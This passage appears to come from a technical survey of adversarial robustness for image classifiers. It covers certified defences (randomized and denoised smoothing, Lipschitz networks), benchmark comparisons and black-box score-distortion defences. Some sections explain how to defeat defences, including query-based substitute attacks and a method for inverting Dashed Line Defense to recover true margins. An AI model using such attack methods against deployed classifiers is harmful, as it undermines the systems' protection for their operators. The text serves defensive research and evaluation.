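When an attacker changes an image from x to x + δ, the distribution of its noisy copies also shifts by δ. The noise is much larger than the perturbation, so the old and new distributions overlap heavily. The proof must bound how much the vote can change in the worst case.

Cohen and colleagues look for the base classifier that would help the attacker most, among all those that give the winning label to a share p of the copies around x. It turns out to be a linear classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Since a share p of the cloud must lie on the near side, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the share of copies with the original label is

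Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), the certified radius. In the example, the boundary is 0.64 away. A perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the share from 90% to 61%, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%. The real base classifier does at least this well.

The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, which can be a network of any size or design. No larger radius can be proved from p and σ alone, because the base classifier might be the worst-case one.

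### Samples and computing time

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the lower bound on p is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, so sampling error reduces the radius only slightly. It matters more for large radii. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound on p is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, so with σ = 0.25 no image can have a certified radius above about 0.95.

Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet images this way at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Predicting without a radius is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

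Noise also lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images, because an ordinary network does badly on them. On ImageNet, the best noise level for a radius of 0.5 gave 49% certified accuracy and 67% clean accuracy, and the best level for a radius of 3.0 gave 12% and 44%.

### Denoised smoothing

Denoised smoothing, introduced in 2020, denoises each noisy copy of the input before an ordinary classifier labels it. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier. The first denoisers were custom-built and gave only 33% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

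Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced them with a ready-made diffusion model. Such a model expects the same mix of image and noise as in DiffPure, so the defence multiplies each noisy copy by √ᾱₜ and selects the noise level t at which

σ² = (1 − ᾱₜ) / ᾱₜ

For example, noise of 0.5 on colour values from 0 to 1 becomes 1.0 on the diffusion model's scale from −1 to 1, so ᾱₜ has to be 0.5. The model then estimates the clean image in a single pass, which was more accurate and much faster than gradual denoising. Carlini and colleagues suggest that every extra step adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original. DiffPure also adds noise and removes it, but it has no certificate because it lacks the vote and the bound on p.

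A newer method, which needed no new training, reached 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57.0% for the best earlier method. Its clean accuracy was 82.8%. By a radius of 1.5 it no longer did better than earlier methods, and at 3.0 its certified accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier one.

Later work has mostly improved either speed or results at larger radii. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, observe that the denoiser misjudges the noise, so its output differs from a natural image. They search for the noise that misleads the classifier most after denoising, and train the classifier on the resulting images. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train one network to produce similar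 features for an image at every noise level, which makes a separate denoiser unnecessary.

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at several l2 radii, using the best noise level for each radius:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 43.0 | 22.0 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned for CIFAR-10 | 65.5 | 35.5 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 |
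| Lei and colleagues | 61.4 | 39.2 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 62.8 | 46.6 | 74 | 64 | 40 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest ImageNet figures, but they tested only 100 images, so the 74% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Fine-tuning with random noise instead of the most misleading noise gave 68% at the same radius. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, the 2022 method still scores higher, probably because it used a much larger classifier pretrained on extra images.

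The clearest gain from Lei and colleagues' network is speed. With 10,000 noisy copies, a small version certifies an ImageNet image in 6 seconds and reaches 62.6% certified accuracy at 0.5. In the same tests, the method of Carlini and colleagues, using a smaller classifier than in the original paper, took almost four minutes and reached 61.0%. DensePure, which denoises each copy gradually and repeats this several times, took 52 minutes and reached 64.6%.

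### A different noise level for each image

Low noise limits the largest radius that can be certified, while high noise hides details needed to classify some images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore uses one smoothed classifier to select the noise level for each image and another to label the image. The selection needs its own certificate, because an attacker might otherwise change the label by changing the selected noise level. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii.

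On CIFAR-10, this method gave 45.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and 8.8% at 1.75. At the same radii, a model with a fixed noise level of 0.5 gave 49.5% and 0%, and one with a fixed level of 1.0 gave 32.2% and 7.3%, though neither had the extra fine-tuning. The method therefore extends the range of radii one system can certify, but loses some accuracy at small radii. Certification took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

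### Lipschitz-constrained networks

The one-nearest-neighbour guarantee used a Lipschitz constant L to limit how far a network's features can move. Here L applies to the list of class scores, which a change δ to the input can move by at most L‖δ‖₂. For a classifier that chooses the highest score, the certified l2 radius is

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

The √2 is there because an attacker closes the gap fastest by lowering the highest score and raising the second-highest by equal amounts. If the scores can move a Euclidean distance of d, each of the two can change by d/√2, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 · d. With L = 1 and scores of 3.0 for "dog" and 2.2 for "cat", the radius is 0.8/1.41, or 0.57. The defender needs only one pass through the network and no random sampling, so the result has no sampling error.

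A small L is hard to find. Computing the exact constant of a network is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so designers multiply the constants of the layers. The product is always a valid upper bound but often a very loose one. If each of 20 layers can double the size of a change, the product is about a million, and even a gap of 10 between the scores gives a radius of less than 0.00001.

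Designers therefore build each layer so that it cannot enlarge a change in its input. Orthogonal matrices do this because they rotate or reflect a list of signals without altering its length. They also avoid shrinking changes, which would narrow the gap between scores for no benefit. But keeping the matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, which kept earlier networks small.

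*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduced this cost and trained networks with up to two billion parameters. Each training step rotates a matrix slightly instead of adding a correction to it, so the matrix stays almost exactly orthogonal. To combine information from neighbouring parts of the image, the network shifts some of its signals one position up, down, left or right. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the signals, with or without a change of sign, and does nothing else. The network also replaces ReLUs with a function that takes the absolute value of some signals and leaves the others unchanged.

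These are the best results for each dataset. A radius of 0.14 corresponds to 36/255, a common choice for these networks:

| Data | l2 radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Clean accuracy falls moderately on CIFAR-10 and very sharply on ImageNet. The undefended classifiers that Carlini and colleagues used had clean accuracies of 97.9% on CIFAR-10 and 88.6% on ImageNet, although they were trained on more data. Smoothing also certifies more images at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 it certifies 65.5% of images at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. On ImageNet, even the 2019 version of smoothing certified 37% at a radius of 1.0.

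LipNeXt is still a large improvement for this kind of network, since the best earlier one in the comparison had 14.2% at that radius. Accuracy was still rising with model size. A single pass may be worth the lower accuracy to a defender who needs a certificate for every prediction in real time.

### Small radii and high dimensions

The main objection to certified defences is that their guarantees cover very small changes. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an l2 change of 0.14 alters each colour value by less than one step out of 255. An l2 guarantee needs a radius of 1.74 to cover every change within the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255. Sun and colleagues certify 8.8% of the images at a radius of 1.75, while the best adversarially trained networks keep about 75% accuracy under attack at 8/255. The gap is large enough to matter, even though the two figures measure different things.

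Part of the gap comes from converting between norms, because an l2 guarantee of 1.74 also covers many perturbations outside the l-infinity budget, such as a large change to a few values. Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* states that this simple conversion achieves state-of-the-art certified l-infinity robustness.

The conversion divides the l2 radius by the square root of the number of values in the image. A 224-pixel-square ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees only about 0.3/255 in the l-infinity norm. Higher resolution alone does not change the l-infinity guarantee, however, because larger images tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues argue. If an image's width and height grow from 56 to 224 pixels, averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels recovers the smaller image and cuts the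 noise to a quarter. The classifier can therefore handle four times as much noise, which makes the certified l2 radius four times as large. The square root of the number of values also grows fourfold, so the l-infinity guarantee stays the same.

### One norm at a time

Gaussian smoothing certifies against changes of limited l2 length, which gives little protection against some other kinds of attack. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of l2 length √3 (about 1.73), which exceeds most certified radii. A slight rotation or shift that people barely notice can change thousands of values, so it usually falls far outside the radius. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to overlook such attacks and drop other precautions.

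Different noise distributions protect against different kinds of change. Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise, gives guarantees against changes measured in the l1 norm. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses uniform noise for the same norm and reports 77.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 3, computed on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, inexpensive computer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, which certifies regions that are not round. With each of these methods, the defender must still foresee what kind of change an attacker will make.

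### The chance of a false certificate

Smoothing with 99.9% confidence can issue a false certificate for up to one image in a thousand, which Hu and colleagues consider too many for security-critical uses. The radius formula suggests that this risk can be lowered with only a small reduction in radius, and without the many extra noisy copies that they argue would be needed. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies agree and σ is 0.5, lowering the permitted risk from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the permitted risk.

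Cullen and colleagues also warn that a certificate helps an attacker by showing where adversarial examples cannot be. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This may slow a black-box attacker, but white-box attackers can compute the certified radius themselves.

### Why an attack cannot refute a correct certificate

Unlike measured robust accuracy, a certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, including those no attack has tried. Gradient masking cannot inflate it because it doesn't use the attacker's gradients. If the proof is correct and the software implements it correctly, a stronger attack won't find an adversarial example within the radius, except for the small probability of error that randomized smoothing allows.

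An attacker can still use a change that is larger than the guarantee covers, or one of a different kind. Smoothing also has a weakness just inside the certified radius, because the proof covers an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, while a real system uses a limited number. An attacker can choose a perturbation that brings the vote close to a tie, which makes the system abstain most of the time instead of giving the correct label.

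Faulty code can also invalidate a certificate:

- A radius computed on the diffusion model's colour scale has to be halved for values from 0 to 1. Forgetting this step doubles every certified radius.
- The proof assumes fresh random noise. If the software reuses the same noise, an attacker who learns it can look for a perturbation that fools those particular copies.
- LipNeXt's training uses an approximation that breaks exact orthogonality slightly, and Hu and colleagues correct the matrices once per pass through the training data. If small errors remained and each of 32 layers stretched changes by 0.1%, L would be 1.03 and the stated radii about 3% too large. The defender should therefore measure L on the finished network.

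Running PGD inside the certified radius is still worthwhile. For a Lipschitz network, a single successful attack means that the code or the proof contains an error. For smoothing, the tester should repeat the vote with many more copies before concluding this, to rule out an unlucky draw.

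## Comparing robustness, cost and the attacker's access

Robustness figures for different defences come from different datasets, norms, perturbation budgets and attacks, and some are certified while others are measured. A defender choosing between methods therefore needs a common reference point.

### The same attack on three networks

The fairest comparison is to run the same attack with the same budget on three networks of the same size: one with the defence, one with no defence and one with adversarial training. Results on the undefended network show how strong the attack is, and results on the adversarially trained one show whether the defence is worth using instead of adversarial training. If the defence is added to an existing network, the tester should also attack that network with the defence switched off.

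*Beware the Black-Box* scores each defence by its gain,

A = D − V

where D is the defended network's accuracy under an attack and V is the undefended network's accuracy under the same attack. The meaning of a gain depends on V. Ten points are a good result if V is 85%, because they stop two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded. If V is 40%, they stop only one sixth.

A weak attack can produce a false gain, such as the 25 points by which the diversity-trained ensemble ADP first seemed to beat an ordinary ensemble. The attack should therefore be strong enough to bring the undefended network's accuracy close to zero.

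A badly trained baseline causes a similar error. Croce and colleagues tested AID-purifier on photographs of house numbers with a budget of 12/255, and it raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 10.5% to 29.1%. But they could get more than 40% with standard adversarial training alone, so the purifier only partly made up for the baseline's poor training.

### The families side by side

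The table gives one or two examples from each family, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 unless the first column gives another test. AT stands for adversarial training, and a dash marks a missing figure. Cost is relative to one pass through an ordinary network.

| Defence | First figure (%) | Strongest test (%) | Baseline (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Cost of a prediction | Who ran the strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
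| Adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 0, undefended | 84.6 | 1× | Amini and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all | 13.1 | 0 | 0, undefended | 89.3 | About 1× | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Neighbour vote on AT features | Just over 50 | 36.7 | 31.7, AT under PGD | – | Search of stored images | The designers of ASK |
| Bayesian network, variational | – | 5.3 | 4.7, undefended | 94.8 | Many passes | Feng and colleagues |
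| Adv-BNN (STL-10, about 9/255) | 37.6 | 30.3 | 30.6, AT | 59.9 | 10–20× | Zimmermann |
| Consistency training | 48.6 | 48.6 | 47.6, AT | 86.5 | 1× | Its designers |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2 | 63.7 | 63.7, AT | 88.0 | 8× | Croce and colleagues |
| Contrastive correction | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4, AT | – | 407× | Croce and colleagues |
| ADP ensemble (2.6/255) | 48.4 | 0 | 23.4, undefended, weak attack | 93.4 | 3× | Tramèr and colleagues |
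| Error-correcting codes | 57 | Below 5 | – | – | Four networks | Tramèr and colleagues |
| DUCAT (dummy classes) | 58.6 | 29.5 | About 49, AT | 88.8 | 1× | Yu and colleagues |
| DiffPure, one purification | 70.6 | 45.7 | 51.2, AT, similar network | 89.0 | About 100 denoising steps | Du and colleagues |
| Robust diffusion classifier | 75.7 | 75.7 | – | – | Up to 10,000 diffusion runs | Its designers |
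| Denoised smoothing (ImageNet, l2 0.5) | 71.1, certified | Proof | – | 82.8 | Thousands of noisy copies | Its designers |
| LipNeXt (l2 0.14) | 81.7, certified | Proof | – | 92.7 | 1× | Its designers |

None of the retested defences clearly beats adversarial training. The neighbour vote scores five points above its baseline, but the two figures come from different attacks. The anti-adversary, contrastive correction and Adv-BNN score at or just below their baselines, while DUCAT and DiffPure are further below theirs.

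Nine rows contain both an original figure and a lower one from a stronger test, with a median drop of about 15 percentage points. Researchers are more likely to publish a retest that lowers the original figure, so this median probably overstates the typical error. The drops are still a reason not to rank the diffusion classifier's 75.7% alongside figures that have held up under attacks by other groups.

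### Paying once or paying every time

Adversarial training adds computation during training, while most other defences add it to every prediction. If a CIFAR-10 network trains for 200 passes through 50,000 images, and an ordinary training step on one image takes as much computation as three predictions, ordinary training takes as much as 30 million predictions. Adversarial training takes nine times as much, equivalent to another 240 million predictions.

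The extra computation needed for adversarial training would be enough to run contrastive correction on only about 590,000 images, or the anti-adversary on 34 million. For a service that handles more images than this, adversarial training takes less computation overall. The comparison is different for models such as CLIP, which take too much computation to retrain.

Nearest-neighbour defences, variational inference and ensembles also need more memory. Adversarial training needs no extra memory for predictions, but it lowers accuracy on clean inputs, which may be its largest drawback for a system that is rarely attacked.

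### Adding a defence to adversarial training

Designers often suggest combining their method with adversarial training, on the assumption that the two kinds of protection add up. Five combinations on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 suggest otherwise:

| Addition | Adversarial training alone (%) | First figure with the addition (%) | Strongest test with the addition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 43.6 | 50.0 | 0.16 |
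| ME-Net | Over 40 | 50 | 32 |
| Mixup inference | 42.5 | About 57 | 43.9 |
| Hedge Defense | 63.0 | 65.7 | 61.0 |
| AID-purifier | 49.3 | 52.7 | 43.8 |

ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and fills the gaps, shows how adding a defence to adversarial training can reduce robustness. Its training attack used BPDA with a single random set of deleted pixels at each step. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 sets, which gave a much stronger attack than any the network had trained on. As with k-winners-take-all, the network had probably learned from adversarial examples that were too weak.

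Their tests also support part of ME-Net's design. They took a network trained on the reconstructed images without adversarial training, removed the reconstruction step and attacked the network directly. They could not get its accuracy below 10%, so training on reconstructed images had made the network itself slightly robust.

Mixup inference and Hedge Defense work only at prediction time, so they cannot weaken the training, but they add almost no robustness. Mixup inference's lead of 1.4 points was measured with an attack of 50 steps and no restarts, and Tramèr and colleagues expected more work on the attack to reduce it. Croce and colleagues tried Hedge Defense on two other robust networks, and accuracy stayed at 59.2% on one and rose from 45.0% to 45.2% on the other.

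Changing the rule for adversarial training can also reduce robustness. Asymmetrical adversarial training, a method from 2020, gives each class its own detector and chooses the class whose detector scores highest. Each detector learns to give low scores to attacked images of other classes, but is trained only on unaltered images of its own class. An attacker can therefore lower the correct detector's score. With a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images, an attack that targeted each wrong class in turn reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

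Most of the additions that seem to help do so by improving the training itself. Examples are consistency training, the neighbour-based loss in ASK and the fine-tuning of diffusion purifiers on attacked images. Their gains range from about one point to nine, all measured in the designers' own tests. The sparsifying step in the current record holder is an exception, but its gain of 1.6 points has not yet been checked with an adaptive test on the large network.

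### Perturbations outside the plan

*Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that adversarial training may protect less well against attacks that differ from the one used in training. The effect depends on both the norm and the size of the new attack's perturbation budget. Croce and colleagues tested a network trained for l-infinity robustness, which kept 53.9% accuracy at its training budget of 8/255 and 59.1% at an l2 budget of 0.5. Adding a layer that solves a differential equation was supposed to raise the l2 accuracy to about 68%, but the accuracy with the layer was 58.2%.

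Adversarial training protects less well as the attack budget grows. In the tests of the purifier ADBM, the best network trained against l-infinity attacks kept only 29.0% accuracy under l2 attacks with a budget of 1, compared with 63.3% for ADBM. A purifier is therefore the better choice against a norm the network wasn't trained against, although it does worse than adversarial training on the norm used in training.

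A patch attack replaces a small region of the image with any pattern the attacker chooses. An 8-by-8 patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers only 6% of the picture, but it can change 192 colour values across their full range. The l2 length of this change can reach √192, or about 13.9, which is far larger than any certified radius in the table.

Most adaptive tests on patches concern object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed one defence, SAC, while another, PAD, remained robust. It explains PAD's success partly by the fact that gradients are hard to optimise through the large segmentation model PAD uses to find the patch. It attributes the resilience of a third defence, DIFFender, to the randomness of a diffusion model. Both explanations also describe gradient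 masking, so these defences need tests with gradient-free attacks and proper averaging over randomness before a defender relies on them.

Blur, fog and sensor noise need a separate test because no attacker chooses them to raise the loss. A test-time defence that fails against PGD attacks may still work well on these corruptions.

### An attacker with queries and training data

*Beware the Black-Box* tested nine defences against an attacker who cannot see the weights but can query the system and has some or all of its training images. The attacker relabels these images by querying the defended system and trains a substitute network on the new labels. The attacker then makes adversarial images using the substitute and submits them to the defended system. The attack is adaptive because the substitute learns to imitate both the defence and the classifier.

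The study used CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.05, about 13/255, and Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 0.1. On each dataset, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network for all six methods of producing the adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all and ADP did about as well as no defence or slightly worse. Error-correcting codes did worse than no defence unless the attacker had only 1% of the training data.

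Three defences passed the 25-point mark on at least one dataset:

- Buffer Zones sends differently transformed copies of the image to several classifiers and flags the image unless all of them agree. With eight classifiers it gained 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attack on the undefended network, but clean accuracy fell by 17 points.
- The Odds Are Odd flags images whose scores change suspiciously when the system adds noise. It gained 31.9 points on CIFAR-10 in the same test, but averaged only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST across attackers with different amounts of data.
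- Barrage of Random Transforms applies a random series of operations, such as compression, swirling and noise. A version with six operations passed the mark on Fashion-MNIST and lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. On CIFAR-10, the version with ten had only about 48% clean accuracy.

Both successful CIFAR-10 defences are detectors, so their gains can't be compared with those of a defence that has to give the right label. Detectors also leave the attacker with less training data, because a flagged image has no class label that can be used to train the substitute model.

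For seven of the nine defences on Fashion-MNIST, the adaptive attack, which queried the defence for labels, had a success rate at least 20 points higher than an otherwise identical attack that used the original labels. A transfer test without queries can therefore make a defence look much safer than it is. Tramèr and colleagues add that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

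### Defences that distort the scores

Many online classifiers return a score for each class. An attacker can send slightly altered images and track the margin between the two highest scores. Square Attack keeps each change that lowers the margin. Some defences counter this by altering the reported scores while leaving the label unchanged.

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (AAA), a method from 2022, divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ. Its linear version reverses the order within each interval. If τ is 6, true margins of 5 and 4 appear as 1 and 2, so a change from 5 to 4, which helps the attacker, looks harmful to the attack. An attacker can defeat this version by keeping the changes that seem to raise the margin. The sine version mixes rising and falling stretches to prevent this.

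Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, showed that an attacker can beat the sine version by alternately trying to lower and raise the margin, switching whenever progress stops. Their defence, DLD, cuts each interval into narrow strips. With default settings, it reports a true margin L between 0 and 6 as 1.8 + 0.7L in every other strip and as 1.8 − 0.3L in the rest.

For example, a true margin of 5.1 appears as 5.37, and one of 5.0 appears as 0.30. An attacker who reaches 5.0 thinks the attack has nearly succeeded. A margin of 4.0 then appears as 0.60 and one of 3.0 as 3.90, so the attacker rejects both and gets stuck.

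The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs for RegNet-Y, a convolutional network. The budget was 0.05 and the attacker had 2,500 queries per image. In the last column, the attacker sometimes accepts a change that looks harmful, and does so less often as the attack goes on.

| Defence | Plain Square Attack (%) | Reversing direction (%) | Accepting some worse changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
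| None | 3.1 | 6.9 | 61.5 |
| AAA, sine version | 61.7 | 41.5 | 62.6 |
| AAA, linear version | 79.9 | 17.5 | 68.5 |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4 | 77.7 | 66.3 |

DLD has the highest worst-case accuracy, at 66.3%, but the attack that produced this figure was weak. It left even the undefended network with 61.5% accuracy, so DLD's result may be due more to the weak attack than to the defence.

Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on how often a plain attack can succeed against a randomised version of DLD. With these settings, if no single change moves the margin by more than 0.5, the attack's chance of success is at most 0.5¹¹, or about 1 in 2,000, even with unlimited queries. In the experiment, the plain attack succeeded on almost a quarter of the images, so the proof's assumptions evidently do not hold for many real images.

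The formula has another weakness, which none of the tested attacks used. For true margins between 0 and 6, one kind of strip gives reported values of 1.8 or less, and the other gives values of 1.8 or more. An attacker who knows the settings can therefore tell which kind of strip a reported value came from and calculate the true margin. For example, a reported 0.30 must come from a true margin of (1.8 − 0.30)/0.3 = 5.0. Plain Square Attack could then use the true margins, as it does against the undefended network. The defence depends on keeping its settings secret, and an attacker might be able to estimate them from the pattern of reported scores.

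Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, distort the scores differently for each image. Let f be the true margin and f̃ the reported one. Their defence looks for scores that minimise

⟨∇ₓf, ∇ₓf̃⟩

which is small or negative when the two gradients point in different directions. The label stays the same, and the reported probabilities may differ from the true ones by at most 0.5 in total. The defence needs the network's own gradients and adds about 15% to the time for a prediction, whereas DLD adds almost nothing.

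Javeri and colleagues' defence lowered the success rate of Square Attack, with 1,000 queries per image, from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, while AAA lowered it to 43.4%. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, AAA did better, with the attack succeeding 26.7% of the time compared with 33.8% for their defence. When they tried two adaptive attacks on the transformer, the highest success rate was 30.1% against their defence and 40.5% against AAA.

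The two adaptive attacks on gradient confusion were no stronger than the plain attack, which suggests that they did not suit the defence. One sent each query ten times and averaged the answers, but this defence always gives the same answer to the same query, so nine of the ten queries were wasted. The other reversed direction when progress stopped, a tactic designed against AAA.

The distortion is also modest. Over 100 steps on CIFAR-10, the direction implied by the reported scores was on average 25 to 28 degrees from the true one. At 27 degrees, the paper's theory predicts that an attacker who makes very small random changes misjudges at least 27/180 (15%) of them. This would slow an attack, but an attacker who makes enough queries might still succeed, so the defence needs testing with many more than 1,000 queries.

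### Why white-box and black-box rankings differ

Hiding the weights helps some defences much more than others, so which of two defences is more robust can depend on the attacker's access. DiffPure, for example, does worse than the best adversarially trained networks when the attacker uses exact gradients, but it did better than them under query and transfer attacks on images of house numbers. This may be because its random noise hides the effect of a small change to the image.

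Gradient masking can also change the measured ranking of defences by making a weak one look strong in a white-box test. By contrast, AAA, DLD and gradient confusion block attacks that use the model's scores, but a white-box attacker can bypass them by attacking the underlying network. They also do not stop an attacker who uses only the labels, because they leave the labels unchanged.

### Choosing by use

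A defender should first decide which changes an attacker could make and how large those changes could be, then find the most restrictive condition listed below that applies.

- If the use needs a proof, the choice depends on the radius. A Lipschitz-constrained network suits small l2 radii and real-time decisions, while denoised smoothing is better from a radius of about 0.5 upwards if each image can wait for thousands of passes. Neither can yet certify most images against the full l-infinity budget of 8/255, so a defender who needs that guarantee should not rely on the classifier alone.
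- If the weights are public or likely to leak, adversarial training is the best choice, with the largest network the budget allows and a consistency term if it helps. Secret databases and distorted scores add little here. If the attacker's norm is unknown, a diffusion purifier fine-tuned on attacked images is worth testing despite its slower predictions.
- If attackers can reach only an interface, the network still needs adversarial training or purification, because perturbations prepared on public models can work on hidden ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers can also try several versions in private before using one. The interface should return only labels if users can do without scores, and it should limit or monitor repeated queries. If users need scores, distorting them can add a second layer of protection.
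- If computing power is scarce at prediction time, adversarial training again comes first, because all its extra computation happens beforehand. Pruning the trained network can save more, but the defender has to measure robust accuracy again afterwards. Ensembles, Bayesian averaging, purification and test-time correction all multiply the work for every image.
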